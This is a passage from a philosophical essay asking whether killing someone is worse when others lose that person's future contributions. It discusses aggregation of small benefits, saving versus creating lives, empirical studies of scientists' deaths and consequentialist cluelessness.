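The difference mattered in *Riggs v. Colis*. Colis said he had drawn his knife only to defend himself. The Idaho Court of Appeals noted that nobody had threatened him, Knapp had not brandished a weapon or moved towards him, and Riggs was already on his hands and knees. A jury could infer from these facts that Colis wanted to keep Knapp away from Riggs.

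Samuel Rickless warns that malice can distort our judgement of safety-net cases. He argues that a passer-by who moves the net to catch five other people only allows the first person to die. Cases in which the killer does not hate the patients avoid this distortion. A rival manufacturer might murder the researcher to protect his sales. He doesn't want anyone to die, but his plan works only if patients go without the new drug. Another man might murder the researcher because he wrongly believes that the drug is poisonous. Both aim to stop the same contributions, yet the manufacturer seems worse. A killer's intention to harm the patients, or willingness to profit from their harm, apparently makes these murders worse, while the aim of stopping someone's work does not in itself.

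Quinn also separates how much it takes to override a right from how much blame someone deserves for violating it. The police need less justification than an ordinary citizen to enter a home without permission, but an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, morally worse. He thinks blame depends more on motive and expected harm than on how easily circumstances can override the right. The soldier and the manufacturer can therefore deserve more blame than an ordinary murderer even if every victim's right not to be killed is equally strong.

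### The researcher who was never conceived

If a couple decide not to have the child who would have become the researcher, the patients also lose 1,000 years. Counted in years alone, the loss is greater than in the murder, because the researcher's first 40 years never happen either. If all 80 years of the researcher's life would have been good, the total is 1,080 years, compared with 1,040 for the murder.

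Total utilitarians think we should maximize total well-being, whether by improving people's lives or by adding happy people. Other things being equal, they value creating a good life as much as saving one. Chappell (2022), in *Saving Lives vs Creating Lives*, objects that funding fertility treatment is not an adequate substitute for funding bednets that protect children from malaria.

He first considers whether death is bad in itself because it thwarts people's plans. He thinks it may be, but only to a limited extent, because otherwise a short, happy life that ended painlessly could be worse than no life at all. He imagines a society in which some fetuses die painlessly almost as soon as they become sentient, and doubts that preventing these brief existences could take priority over saving lives.

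Chappell's main explanation is that we have two kinds of reasons. *Person-directed reasons* come from concern for a particular individual who already exists or will exist whatever we decide. *Impersonal reasons* are reasons to make the world better, whoever benefits. We have both kinds of reason to save a child, but only an impersonal reason, which is weaker, to create one. Killing someone harms and wrongs that person, whereas nobody is wronged when we don't conceive someone.

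A reader suggested measuring the difference by the share of the value of saving a life that is impersonal. The share is 1 for total utilitarians and 0 for people who see no value in creating happy lives. Chappell replied that he would be most comfortable around 0.5 but could easily be persuaded of anything from 0.2 to 0.8. At 0.5, creating two good lives would be about as valuable as saving one of the same length.

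The reader thought the share should be close to 1. Suppose you could either use an instant artificial womb to give a woman the baby she wants or save another woman's newborn from a painless death. If both mothers would be equally happy and both children would have equally good lives, it seems hard to prefer one to the other. Chappell answered that we might be equally glad of either child afterwards, but that beforehand we have more reason to help the one who already exists.

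Chappell's distinction does less to explain why the patients' loss of 1,000 years matters so little when the couple decide not to have a child. With a weight of 0.5, the researcher's 80 unlived years count as 40, and the total comes to 1,040, the same as for the murder. The patients' years keep their full weight because the patients will exist whatever the couple decide. Chappell does not have to conclude that the two acts are equally wrong, since he also thinks we have especially strong reasons not to harm or wrong particular people. But to explain why the couple may disregard the patients' loss, we need something like Quinn's argument about the body. A duty to have a child for the patients' sake would intrude on the couple's lives even more than a duty to keep working would intrude on the researcher's.

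In an exchange on an internet forum, an essayist and a reader disagreed about whether creating a life is comparable to saving one. The essayist had estimated that, even on pessimistic assumptions, an hour of work on preventing human extinction saves about one life, meaning that of a future person who would otherwise never exist. The reader doubted that letting such a person exist is "even on a comparable scale" with letting an existing person go on living, and called it deceptive to describe both as saving a life. The essayist changed the essay's title and began to write of lives "saved from nonexistence", but still held that creating a life and saving one are roughly equal in value, setting aside effects such as grief.

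The complaint about wording is fair, because "saving a life" suggests that somebody would otherwise die. The claim that preventing a death and adding a life cannot be compared is harder to defend, because we could then not say that it would be a mistake to save one person today if that prevented every future generation from existing. Cold Takes' *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths* reports "very mixed feelings" about treating the two as equally good. Such feelings make sense on Chappell's view, which gives future lives some weight but less than existing ones.

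Total utilitarians can accept that killing is usually worse than not creating someone. A murder causes grief and fear and wastes what others have invested in the victim, and a couple who put off having a child may have an equally happy one later. In practice, nobody can tell which conception would produce a great researcher, but in the example everyone knows the numbers. Unless the murder's side effects outweigh the 40-year difference, they must say that the couple's decision has the worse result. They could follow Godwin in separating motive from criterion, and blame the murderer more because people willing to kill are dangerous. That explains why we should fear murderers more than childless couples, but it doesn't explain why the couple have done nothing wrong.

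## A novelist's readers and one life: can small benefits add up to a killing?

The researcher's patients would each lose decades, so it is easy to see why their deaths might make a murder worse. Fénelon's readers would have lost far less, and his case left open whether many small losses can add up to something as serious as a death. We can imagine a novelist who, like the other victims, is innocent and has 40 good years ahead, and whose unwritten books would have given ten million readers an hour's pleasure each, beyond what they would get from other books.

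Ten million hours is about 1,140 years. If we add that to the novelist's own 40 years, killing the novelist destroys 1,180 years and so is worse than killing the researcher, which destroys 1,040. This count overstates the readers' loss, because a reader without the book still lives through that hour and loses only the difference between a pleasant hour and an ordinary one. If that difference is a tenth of an hour's value, the readers lose the equivalent of 114 years. But that is still nearly three times what the novelist loses, and with a hundred million readers the figure would be 1,140 again. Anyone who finds the comparison absurd has to object to adding up small benefits at all, not only to how much each one is counted for.

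### What "not comparable" can mean

Many people would say that murder and hours of reading are not comparable. They could mean that the two have no common unit, so we can't say how many hours of reading equal a year of life. That doesn't by itself rule out a ranking, since we know that a broken leg is worse than a grazed knee without measuring either. Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, considers the more radical claim that one premature death is neither better nor worse than any number of headaches, nor even roughly equal to them. He points out that this claim would not give most people the result they want. If an act is permissible whenever no alternative is better, killing someone to cure the headaches would be permissible, because leaving the headaches uncured would not be better. If an act has to be at least as good as every alternative, killing is wrong, but so is leaving the headaches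 uncured.

Most people who refuse to compare the two probably do rank them, because they think the murder is worse however many readers are disappointed. One way to get this result is to count each extra reader for less than the one before, so that the total approaches a ceiling but never passes it. Nojoumian's *Partial aggregation for prioritarians* explores related views that cap the moral significance of benefits. An obvious objection to a declining scale is that the ten-millionth reader enjoys the book as much as the first did.

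Another possibility is that the hours of reading and the life are roughly on a par, as the careers of a great novelist and a great composer might be. One more reader would not show that the novelist's career was worth more than the composer's. Norcross notes that some philosophers equate this with incomparability, and he suspects them of confusing it with vagueness. Rough parity is unlikely to be what people mean when they talk about murder, because if ten million hours of reading were roughly on a par with a life, a billion hours should clearly be worth more.

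Finally, the comparison may be possible but disrespectful. In *Should the Numbers Count?*, Taurek (1977) imagines asking a stranger to suffer considerable pain so that each member of a crowd can avoid a lesser one. He thinks it would be "contemptible" for someone in the crowd to ask the stranger to consider the group's total suffering. A publisher who told the novelist's children how many reader-hours their parent had been worth would insult them in a similar way. But an insulting comparison can still be accurate, so this objection alone doesn't show the sum is wrong. Taurek also thinks that adding up different people's suffering is confused.

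### Adding up everything, or nothing

Full aggregation is the view that enough small losses can always outweigh a large one. Norcross argues that consequentialists should accept what he calls *life for headaches*, the claim that it would be permissible to kill an innocent person to prevent a large enough finite number of minor headaches. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, points out that standard theories giving priority to the worse off, or some weight to equality, also let headaches outweigh a life, though they require more headaches. Suppose the novels were already finished and a firefighter could carry out either the recluse or the only manuscript. A firefighter who accepted full aggregation would take the manuscript.

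Taurek rejects adding even when every loss is a death. He imagines having a drug that can save either David, who needs all of it, or five strangers, who need a fifth each. If he had no special concern for any of the six, he would flip a coin, and he would do the same with fifty on one side. Many people find it obvious that he should save the five because their deaths would be worse. Taurek imagines David asking, "Worse for whom?" Each of the five would lose only his own life, and nobody would suffer a loss five times as great as David's. When choosing which objects to save from a burning building, Taurek would count them because he cares about their combined value, but he cares about people's losses because of what those losses mean to the people themselves.

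On this view, no reader loses more than an hour, however many readers there are, but none of the researcher's 25 patients loses more than one life either. Taurek mentions someone "close to discovering some wonder drug" as the kind of special case that people who count numbers have in mind.

Taurek also argues that David would be allowed to keep the drug if he owned it, so a friend who owned it may give it to him. *Innumerate ethics* (Parfit 1978) tests this reasoning with a choice between saving one stranger's life and saving another's arm. The second stranger might be permitted to save his own arm, and Taurek thinks it follows that we may save it too and let the first stranger die. A natural reply is that people may give extra weight to their arms because the arms are theirs, and a bystander does not have that reason. *Why the numbers should sometimes count* (Sanders 1988) disputes a different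 step. It distinguishes losses *to* people, which do not add up to anyone's loss, from the loss *of* people, and argues that the numbers are always relevant.

Kamm and T. M. Scanlon try to defend counting people without adding up their losses. They argue that if one person is in danger on each side, the reasons to save them balance. When a third person joins one side, the reason to save her should break the tie, because it would be unfair to her if her presence made no difference. Doggett (2009), in *What Is Wrong With Kamm and Scanlon's Arguments Against Taurek*, answers that she does make a difference on Taurek's view. The rescuer may now save her, and must do so if he saves the person beside her. Doggett seems right that fairness alone doesn't refute Taurek. Still, it is more plausible that philosophers haven't yet found the right explanation of why numbers matter than that fifty deaths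 are no worse than one.

### Losses close enough to a death

Kamm and Voorhoeve defend a position between these two, on which losses can be added up against a death only if each is close enough to it in size. Voorhoeve calls his version *Aggregate Relevant Claims* in *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (2014). A person's claim to help is stronger the more they would gain from it and the worse off they would be without it. A claim is relevant if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing with it. On this view, we should satisfy the greatest total of relevant claims, weighted by strength, and ignore irrelevant ones.

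To decide which harms are close enough to death to be weighed against it, Voorhoeve asks what a person may put before a stranger's life. Someone about to become paraplegic may spend his own resources on preventing that, even if a stranger dies of an illness he could have cured. A claim to avoid paraplegia is therefore relevant to a death, and enough such claims can outweigh it. Nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so no number of headaches can outweigh a death. Kamm reasons similarly about sore throats but draws the line elsewhere. Voorhoeve reports in *Why sore throats don't aggregate against a life, but arms do* that she has argued that curing even 10,000 people of paraplegia cannot take priority over saving one life. He finds it absurd to require a health service to choose that way.

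Many people share both judgements behind the middle view. Voorhoeve cites an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and subscribers to a philosophers' mailing list. Of these, 63.9 percent thought that enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh a young adult's death but that no number of mild headaches could. Only 4.1 percent thought both could. Kneer and Viehoff, in *Partial Aggregation*, asked 77 Americans about a hospital that could treat either ten patients with appendicitis, who would otherwise die, or a larger number with harmless cysts on the hand. Of these, 94 percent thought no number of cysts could outweigh the ten deaths. Across six comparisons between illnesses, 58 percent let enough cases of the lesser illness outweigh the more serious one in some comparisons but not others, 39 percent never did and 3 percent always did.

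The novelist's contributions drop out on this view. A reader who could either enjoy an hour with a novel or save a stranger's life would have to save the stranger, so the hour is irrelevant to a death, and ten million irrelevant hours still count for nothing against it. The five people whom Brock's surgeon would save each stand to lose their lives, so their claims are plainly relevant. (As Kamm told Voorhoeve (2009), in *Frances Kamm*, she would still leave such people out, because they need the doctor and not the resource she is distributing.)

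On the middle view, the distribution of the benefits therefore matters as well as their total size. The researcher's 1,000 years count if they consist of 40 years for each of 25 patients, but not if they consist of an extra hour for each of 8.8 million people. An extra year for each of 1,000 people probably would count, since people may surely keep a year of their own lives rather than give a stranger forty. An extra day for each of 365,000 people is harder to classify. Kneer and Viehoff note the complaint that supporters have not said exactly which losses are relevant, or how many cases of paraplegia outweigh a death. They also found that people's views about how far they may favour themselves were not significantly related to their views about which losses to add up. So people do not seem to use Voorhoeve's test to reach these judgements, though it may still be the right test.

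Novels may also save lives. Voorhoeve observes that a common cold occasionally turns into a life-threatening lung infection, so a health service that treats colds may be preventing deaths. Similarly, if one reader in a million would have died without the comfort of the novelist's books, those books saved ten lives. Those ten lives would count, though the other readers' enjoyment still would not.

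### A chain from deaths to headaches

Norcross objects that we can get from a death to headaches in small steps. One death is less bad than some large number of mutilations, which are less bad than some larger number of slightly lesser injuries, and so on through broken ankles and sprained ankles to mild headaches. Suppose "better than" is transitive, so that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Then one death is less bad than some enormous number of headaches. To block the argument, we would have to find a misfortune so bad that no number of slightly lesser ones could outweigh it. Death is the best candidate, but Norcross asks whether anyone really believes that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of everyone in the universe.

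We could give up transitivity instead, but then someone who has all the options at once may have no best choice. Norcross imagines a trolley driver who can take one of three tracks, causing one death, a million broken legs or ten billion headaches. If the death is better than the broken legs, the broken legs better than the headaches, and the headaches better than the death, then whichever track he chooses, another would have been better.

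Voorhoeve's rule avoids this paralysis by making relevance depend on which options are available. In his example, a thousand cases of paraplegia outweigh one death, and a billion severed fingers outweigh a thousand cases of paraplegia, but losing a finger is irrelevant when compared with losing a life. If we can help either the thousand or the billion, we should save the fingers. If saving the dying man is a third option, the fingers become irrelevant and we should prevent the paraplegia. Critics find this perplexing because it means we should take the trouble to find out whether we could save the man, although we already know that we won't.

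Voorhoeve replies with a case about a spare room. You may decline to take in an asylum seeker for several months, because the disruption would be considerable. Then a friend asks for a similar stay, which you once promised him. You may not break the promise just to live alone, but you may break it to take in the asylum seeker. So the friend's request can make it wrong to live alone even if you never grant it, and you should check whether he really asked. This shows that the pattern isn't irrational in itself. The analogy is imperfect because the friend's claim rests on a promise, while the dying man's rests only on his need.

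Patrick Tomlin's objection to the rule, as Kneer and Viehoff describe it, is harder to answer. Suppose that ten people facing severe impairments narrowly outweigh one dying person. Now add one person facing a mild impairment to the dying person's side and a billion such people to the other side. Under the rule, the billion don't count because they compete with a death, but the one does count because the strongest claim on the other side is only a severe impairment. If the original choice was close enough, we should now switch to the dying person's side, even though we added a billion people to the other.

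Victor Tadros's alternative is to match the strongest claims against each other first and let the weaker ones compete over what remains. The claims of the billion then count again, but a sore throat could also settle a choice between two lives that are equally urgent to save, which Kamm denies. In *The Relevance View*, Mann (2026) defends the middle position against Tomlin and against the worry that nobody can trust intuitions about such vast numbers. She thinks its supporters have to revise it for choices between more than two options, by accepting that claims give us reasons to choose one option over another particular option. *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*, by the economist Sakamoto (2025), constructs consistent rankings that satisfy both a principle requiring aggregation and one limiting it, so the two ideas need not contradict each other if we state them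 carefully enough. In *Partial Aggregation*, Bourguignon, Harney and Mossé (2025), who organised a workshop in Manchester, still listed the consistency of the middle view among the open questions.

### Tiny risks for small conveniences

We also seem to trade lives for conveniences all the time. Norcross points out that a higher speed limit saves many drivers a little time and kills a few people, and that raising it is sometimes reasonable. *Great harms from small benefits grow* (Norcross 1998) turns this into an argument. It is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of death, since we would expect five of them to die. But it is better for five million people to run that risk than for all of them to have a day-long headache. It follows that one death is better than five million headaches. *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance* (Dougherty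 2013) reaches a similar conclusion by repeating a small risk many times. It seems fine to cure someone's headache in a way that carries a tiny risk of killing them, but if we do this often enough, somebody will probably die for the sake of other people's headaches.

A supporter of the middle view can reply that each of these people accepts a small risk for their own benefit. Drivers who want a higher speed limit share its dangers, whereas the novelist's murder would impose certain death on someone who gains nothing from it. This explains why taking an aspirin is reasonable, but it works less well for higher speed limits, which also endanger pedestrians who never drive.

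Broome's example of the painkillers that Britain's health service pays for raises the same problem. Voorhoeve answers that taxpayers may be willing to fund a service more generously if it also treats their colds, in which case treating colds takes no money from dying patients. But minor and life-saving treatments did compete for money in Oregon in 1990. Officials ranking treatments for Medicaid, the public insurance programme for poor people, caused a public outcry when they put tooth capping ahead of treatment for terminal appendicitis because it was more cost-effective. People who tolerate tiny risks may not accept the trade when they can see who would die.

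The hardest problem is deciding whether to judge by people's prospects or by what actually happens to them. Suppose that 25 out of ten million people will someday get the disease that the researcher would have cured, but nobody knows which 25. Each of the ten million can then expect to gain about 53 minutes of life from the research, less than the hour a reader gets from the novelist. If we judge by prospects, the researcher's contributions don't count either. If we judge by results, they do count, because 25 people lose 40 years each, but so do the deaths from a higher speed limit, and no amount of saved time can outweigh those. It is therefore difficult to count the benefits of the research and still allow the higher speed limit. The researcher's case is most secure if the 25 patients are already ill, because their losses are then large whichever way we judge.

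This choice matters beyond medicine. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, considers how to extend the middle view to risk. Longtermism is the view that we should give priority to improving the very long-term future. Curran (2025) argues that the usual case for it depends on an assumption about adding up benefits that sceptics about aggregation can reject.

### Whom to save and how wrong it is to kill

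Voorhoeve limits his argument to public action against naturally occurring harms, where we know what each option will achieve. Taurek's drug case is also about rescue. As with Godwin's fire, we need a further argument to get from rescue to murder, even if we accept full aggregation. Norcross notes that someone could agree that the world would be better with one more death and no headaches, and still think it wrong to kill anyone to bring that about.

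Murder also lacks the conflict that makes small losses irrelevant on Voorhoeve's rule. Claims conflict only if we cannot satisfy them all, and leaving the novelist alone protects both the novelist's life and the readers' hour. So the rule gives us no reason to ignore the readers when we are simply judging the murder.

A conflict does arise if someone tries to justify the killing. Suppose a bystander can save two strangers by diverting a trolley towards the novelist. If the middle view applies to killing as well as to rescue, the readers' hours don't count against the strangers' lives, so diverting the trolley is no harder to justify than if the recluse were on the track. If the surgeon were there, diverting it would save two people but lead to six deaths. By Karhu's test, killing the surgeon is then more wrong than killing the recluse, but killing the novelist is not.

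That test may miss small differences, because hardly anything less than a life could justify a killing. Burning the only manuscript of a finished novel is worse than burning blank paper, partly because of what readers lose, so their lost hours of reading can make a minor wrong worse. Those hours may also make a murder slightly worse. But if they counted at full weight, burning the manuscript would be more than 28 times as bad as killing the recluse, even though the arsonist hurt nobody.

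## The death of a leading scientist: estimating what others lose

In the running example, nobody else could supply the researcher's 1,000 years. When a real scientist dies, colleagues take over some of the work, and a rival may already be close to the same result. Whatever they provide reduces the loss. For the loss to affect how we judge a murder, we need at least a rough estimate of its size.

Suppose the researcher is about to find a treatment that will save 100 lives a year, and that somebody else will find it three years later if the researcher dies. The researcher's death would then lead to 300 more deaths. The successor would still save 4,700 of the 5,000 people whom the treatment would have saved in its first fifty years, so those 4,700 should not be counted as losses. Other assumptions about the successor give very different estimates.

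| What happens if the researcher dies | Lives lost over fifty years |
|---|---|
| Nobody else finds the treatment | 5,000 |
| Someone finds it three years later | 300 |
| Someone finds it three years later, but delays another project by three years that would save 20 lives a year | 360 |
| Finding it takes three years (nine chances in ten) or thirty years (one in ten) | 570 on average |
| An outsider, who would otherwise have stayed away, finds a better treatment three years later that saves 110 lives a year | −170 |

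In the fourth case, the small chance of a long delay accounts for 300 of the 570 lives, more than the short delay does, even though the short delay is much more likely. In the last case, the death saves lives on balance, although 300 people die before the better treatment arrives.

A successor would also greatly reduce the loss in the running example. Suppose the researcher would have saved the 25 patients at even intervals over 40 years, but a successor could take over after three. Fewer than two patients would then die because of the murder, losing a total of about 75 years. On a plain count, killing the researcher would destroy 115 years, down from 1,040 without a successor and less than three times as many as killing the recluse would destroy.

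### Discoveries made twice

Scientists have often made the same discovery independently. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz each developed calculus in the late seventeenth century. In 1858 Alfred Russel Wallace sent Charles Darwin an essay setting out the theory of natural selection, which Darwin had been working on for about twenty years. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray each filed papers for a telephone at the US Patent Office. If discoveries tend to come when the necessary ideas and tools are available, the early death of any one scientist may delay them only a little.

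However, we can't tell how common repeated discoveries are from a list of them, because the list leaves out everything that only one person found. There is also a bias in the other direction, because scientists often drop a problem when someone else publishes the answer, and we never learn how close they were.

A second discoverer may also contribute less than the first. If Darwin had died in 1857, Wallace would still have come up with the theory, but readers would have had to wait for someone to assemble the evidence that Darwin published in *On the Origin of Species* in 1859.

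Delays can also be long. Gregor Mendel published his experiments on inheritance in peas in 1866, and other botanists didn't report similar results until 1900. Yet if Mendel had died before doing the experiments, his contemporaries would probably have lost very little, because hardly anyone noticed his paper. To estimate the loss, we therefore need to know both how long the discovery would have been delayed and what people would have done with it in the meantime.

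### What happens to a star's collaborators

Economists have tried to measure the loss more directly by studying what happens to research after a scientist dies. Sudden deaths are useful because they are unrelated to how the colleagues' work was going. Comparing scientists who have famous colleagues to those who don't would be misleading, since able people seek each other out.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, identified 10,349 elite life scientists in the United States by their grants, citations, patents, prizes and similar honours. Of these stars, 112 died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still doing research. They had written papers with 5,267 medical school faculty members, about 47 coauthors per star. The economists matched almost all of these coauthors with similar scientists whose star collaborators were still alive. They then compared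 how the two groups' output changed, giving more weight to papers in journals that other scientists cite often.

The coauthors' output fell by 5 to 8 percent and did not recover. The 5 percent figure covers only papers written without the star, so missing joint papers don't explain the whole fall. If 47 people each lose 5 to 8 percent of their output, the total loss is about what two to four of them would normally produce.

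Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the coauthors mainly lost a source of ideas, though they could not rule out the loss of the star's influence over journal editors. Coauthors who worked on the most similar topics suffered most, while those at the same institution did no worse than those elsewhere. Coauthors also suffered no more when the star had sat on a government grant panel or had connections to people who did, which suggests that the stars had not merely been helping their friends to get grants. If they had been, their deaths would have redirected money to other scientists, and research as a whole might have lost little.

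The pattern is somewhat different among inventors. In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018) used American tax and patent records from 1996 to 2012 to study the effects of the early deaths of 4,714 inventors, most of whom were presumably much less eminent than the scientists. Eight years after a death, the surviving co-inventors earned 4 percent less than they otherwise would have and produced 15 percent fewer patents, weighted by citations. The effect came from close-knit teams, and the main reason seems to be that people become more productive as they gain experience of working together. A newcomer with the same skills could not immediately replace that experience.

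*Knowledge Transmission Across Ages* (2024), a study of inventors who lose a collaborator, considers whether the collaborator's age at death matters. It suggests that younger inventors may have more up-to-date knowledge, and that colleagues may invest more in relationships with them because they expect to work together for longer. If so, colleagues could lose more when a young inventor dies than the inventor's record so far would suggest.

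### Outsiders who move in

When a dead scientist's collaborators produce less, other people may fill the gap, so the whole field's output need not fall. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin therefore looked at fields instead of coauthors. They studied 452 eminent life scientists, or "stars", who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, some suddenly and some after a long illness. For each paper from a star's laboratory in the star's last five years, they used a search algorithm to find the papers closest to it in subject, and treated these as a field. One field consisted of 72 papers related to a 1998 article on how yeast forms spores, from the laboratory of Ira Herskowitz, who died of cancer in 2003. They compared 3,076 fields that lost a star with 31,142 similar fields whose stars lived.

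Papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7 percent, but papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent. Collaborators had written only about 11 percent of the papers to begin with, so the rise more than made up for the fall. Total output went up by about 5 percent, too small an increase to distinguish confidently from no change.

The additional papers were also unusually good, judged by citations. Outsiders published about 38 percent more papers that ranked among the most cited 1 percent for their year, but they didn't publish more of the least cited papers. Most of these outsiders had done little or no work in the field before. They addressed its central questions but drew on newer ideas from elsewhere, and were less likely to build on the star's work.

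It is unclear why outsiders had waited. Only three of the 452 stars had recently sat on a grant panel, and only three had edited a journal, so few could have kept rivals out directly. The increase was larger when the star was especially eminent, which suggests that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leading figure. It was smaller when the star's collaborators received much of the field's funding, although the evidence is weaker here.

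### What the studies cannot measure

In their 2019 study, Azoulay and colleagues left the stars' own papers out of the counts, so that output would not fall merely because the dead had stopped publishing. This makes sense for measuring how other scientists react, but it omits the most obvious part of what the world has lost. The results alone therefore don't show that science does better without its stars. These stars published an average of 138 papers each in careers of about 33 years, or roughly four a year. Ten more years at that rate would have produced about 40 more papers per star, which the comparison doesn't include.

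The newcomers' work was not all additional either. They published more in the dead star's field, but their total output did not increase, so they must have published less in other fields. They resemble the successor in the table who delays another project. We can't tell whether patients gained or lost without knowing the value of the work the newcomers gave up. The economists call the effect on social welfare ambiguous, though they think the stars' net contribution over a whole career was probably positive.

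The earlier study has a similar gap, because it measures how much collaborators lose when a star dies but not how much the field had gained from the star until then. Azoulay and colleagues write that they can think of "no experiment, natural or otherwise" that would provide the full comparison. They also suspected that other groups might expand to replace the ones that shrank, and the later study found that they did.

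All of these studies measure papers, grants, patents or earnings rather than lives saved. A dull clinical trial may help thousands of patients even if it is cited less than a paper that helps none. The results are also averages, and the studies of scientists' deaths cover the life sciences, where most people work in small groups. A physicist whose project depends on a single expensive machine might be easier or harder to replace.

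The evidence shows that when a leading scientist dies, other people make some of the discoveries that the scientist would have made, but that the death can still be a loss to others. The evidence is too weak to quantify one scientist's lost contributions, or to show that murdering one productive scientist would be a greater loss to the world than murdering another.

### Lenman's bandit

So far we have counted only the effects of a death over a few decades. In a paper published in 2000, the philosopher James Lenman imagined a bandit in the distant past who spares a woman's life. Many generations later, one of her descendants is Adolf Hitler. *The Cluelessness Objection* tells a similar story about a doctor who saves a pregnant woman. If we judge acts by all their actual results, the bandit's mercy and the doctor's skill were disastrous. Killing the woman might have been one of the most beneficial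 acts in history, and others would have gained far more from her death than they lost.

Lenman argues against consequentialism that if an act's results determine whether it is right, and we know almost none of them, then we have almost no idea which acts are right. Lecture notes from MIT apply this argument to the Holocaust. It changed who met whom and which children were born, so a consequentialist could hardly tell whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting it. The notes treat this as a reason to reject the theory, but they also mention possible replies, including that the Holocaust might have happened even if Hitler had never existed.

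The effects of our acts probably don't fade with time, which makes it harder to estimate what others lose when someone is killed. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart thought that they did fade, like ripples on a pond, but Greaves explains in *Cluelessness* why this is unlikely. Helping an old lady across the road slightly delays her, the helper and many of the people they pass. If one of those people conceives a child that day, a delay of a few seconds will almost certainly result in a different child, who will do different things and have different descendants. A murder interferes with other people's lives at least as much, and it also removes any descendants the victim would have had.

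We also cannot expect the good and bad effects to cancel out exactly. Suppose a murder affects 10,000 later events, each equally likely to end a life or save one. The average result is zero, but the actual total will typically be about 80 lives away from zero, in one direction or the other. With a million events, it will be about 800 lives away. Even 80 is about three times the 26 lives lost by killing the researcher. Greaves concludes that we can never be much more than 50 percent confident that one act will actually have better results than another.

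### Whether unknown effects cancel in expectation

She replies that we should compare acts by their expected results, which are the possible results weighted by how likely each one is. Killing the recluse might prevent a future dictator from being born, but sparing the recluse might do so just as easily. If we have no more reason to believe one story than the other, they don't change the difference in expected value between the two acts, which still includes the foreseeable loss of 40 years.

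Lenman objects that this relies on the principle of indifference, on which we should treat possibilities as equally likely when no evidence favours any of them. The principle gives contradictory results if it is applied carelessly. If I know only that you are about to take a book from a shelf, I could divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red" and give each a probability of one half. Or I could list ten colours and give red a probability of one tenth. Greaves accepts that the unrestricted principle is false, but she points out that medical statistics depends on similar reasoning, and thinks the principle is safe to use here because the dictator stories are so evenly matched. A forum post that shares its title with Lenman's paper, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, argues that we need no such principle, because saving a child has an expected value of one life and our ignorance about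 the distant future is not a reason to change that figure.

Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, argues that ignorance about consequences should be no more of a problem for consequentialists than scepticism is for people who believe in a world independent of our minds. Most of us don't give up that belief just because we can't answer the sceptic. This defence may save consequentialism as a theory of what makes acts right, but it doesn't help anyone decide what to do.

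The reply from expected value works less well when we have real but conflicting reasons to expect large effects. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness. Her example is a charity that saves children from malaria by giving out bednets. Saving a child affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. Unlike the two dictator stories, these arguments are not symmetrical, so we cannot assume that they balance. A murder also changes the size of the population, so the same difficulty arises.

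One way to represent this uncertainty is to use a range of reasonable probability estimates instead of a single one. On the most permissive rule that Greaves considers, an act is permissible unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every estimate in the range. Mogensen argues in *Maximal Cluelessness* that many priorities recommended by effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money, are hard to reconcile with this kind of rule. The rule has worse consequences for murder, because a consequentialist who judged only by expected results would have to permit killing the recluse if even one reasonable estimate made it the best option. Someone who believes in rights can forbid the murder without settling whether the world has too many people.

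The debate is still open. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that the problem is worse than she thinks. Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, notes that cluelessness may also threaten theories that don't judge acts solely by their results. Friederich adds that serious attempts to improve the distant future are especially likely to backfire, because their effects are hard to predict. A more recent question is how to allow for important effects that nobody has thought of yet, to which we cannot assign any probability.

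Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, has a more basic objection. He doubts that there is any fact about exactly what would have happened if someone had acted differently. If you had gone to the pub instead of helping an old lady, a coin that someone tossed there might have landed heads, or it might not have. Even if the laws of nature are deterministic, "if you had gone to the pub" does not specify the millisecond you would have walked in, and such details could affect who is born.

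If Hájek is right, there may be no true answer to how many lives a murdered researcher would have saved. The researcher could still have had some chance of saving 25 people and some chance of saving nobody. The victim's own loss also depends on what would have happened, but it is usually much less uncertain. A healthy 40-year-old would very probably have lived for decades, whereas even the best research project can easily fail.

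### What a killer could expect

Hájek imagines a psychopath who connects a doomsday device to a fair coin, so that billions of people will die if it lands heads. Before the toss, it is true only that they might die, not that they would. Setting up the device is still terrible because of that risk, and the psychopath is no less to blame if the coin lands tails and nobody dies.

The same reasoning applies to lost contributions. Suppose two men each murder a researcher who is close to finding a treatment, and neither knows of anybody else working on it. In one case, an unknown rival publishes the treatment a month later. In the other, nobody finds it for ten years. If the treatment would save 100 lives a year, the first murder leads to about eight deaths besides the victim's, and the second leads to 1,000. The second murder is a far worse event, but the second murderer could not have known that,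 so he is no more blameworthy than the first.

We should go by what the killer's evidence supported, not by what he happened to believe. A man who murders a doctor in a remote town cannot reduce his guilt by saying he assumed another doctor would turn up. But if he knew a replacement had already arrived, he could reasonably expect the patients to lose much less.

Most killers know little about their victims' work. Suppose that one stranger in 10,000 would have given other people 1,000 extra years of life, and that the rest would have given them none. On those figures, a robber who kills a stranger takes decades from the victim and an expected tenth of a year, or about five weeks, from other people. That expected loss to others is the same whether or not the victim turns out to be the one in 10,000. So even someone who thinks that lost contributions make a murder worse can blame the robber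 equally in both cases.

The bandit could not have known anything about Hitler either. Sparing the woman does not make him blameworthy for the Holocaust, and if he had killed her, he would have been an ordinary murderer who happened to prevent it. Remote effects like these can make an enormous difference to how well history goes, but they don't affect how we should judge him.

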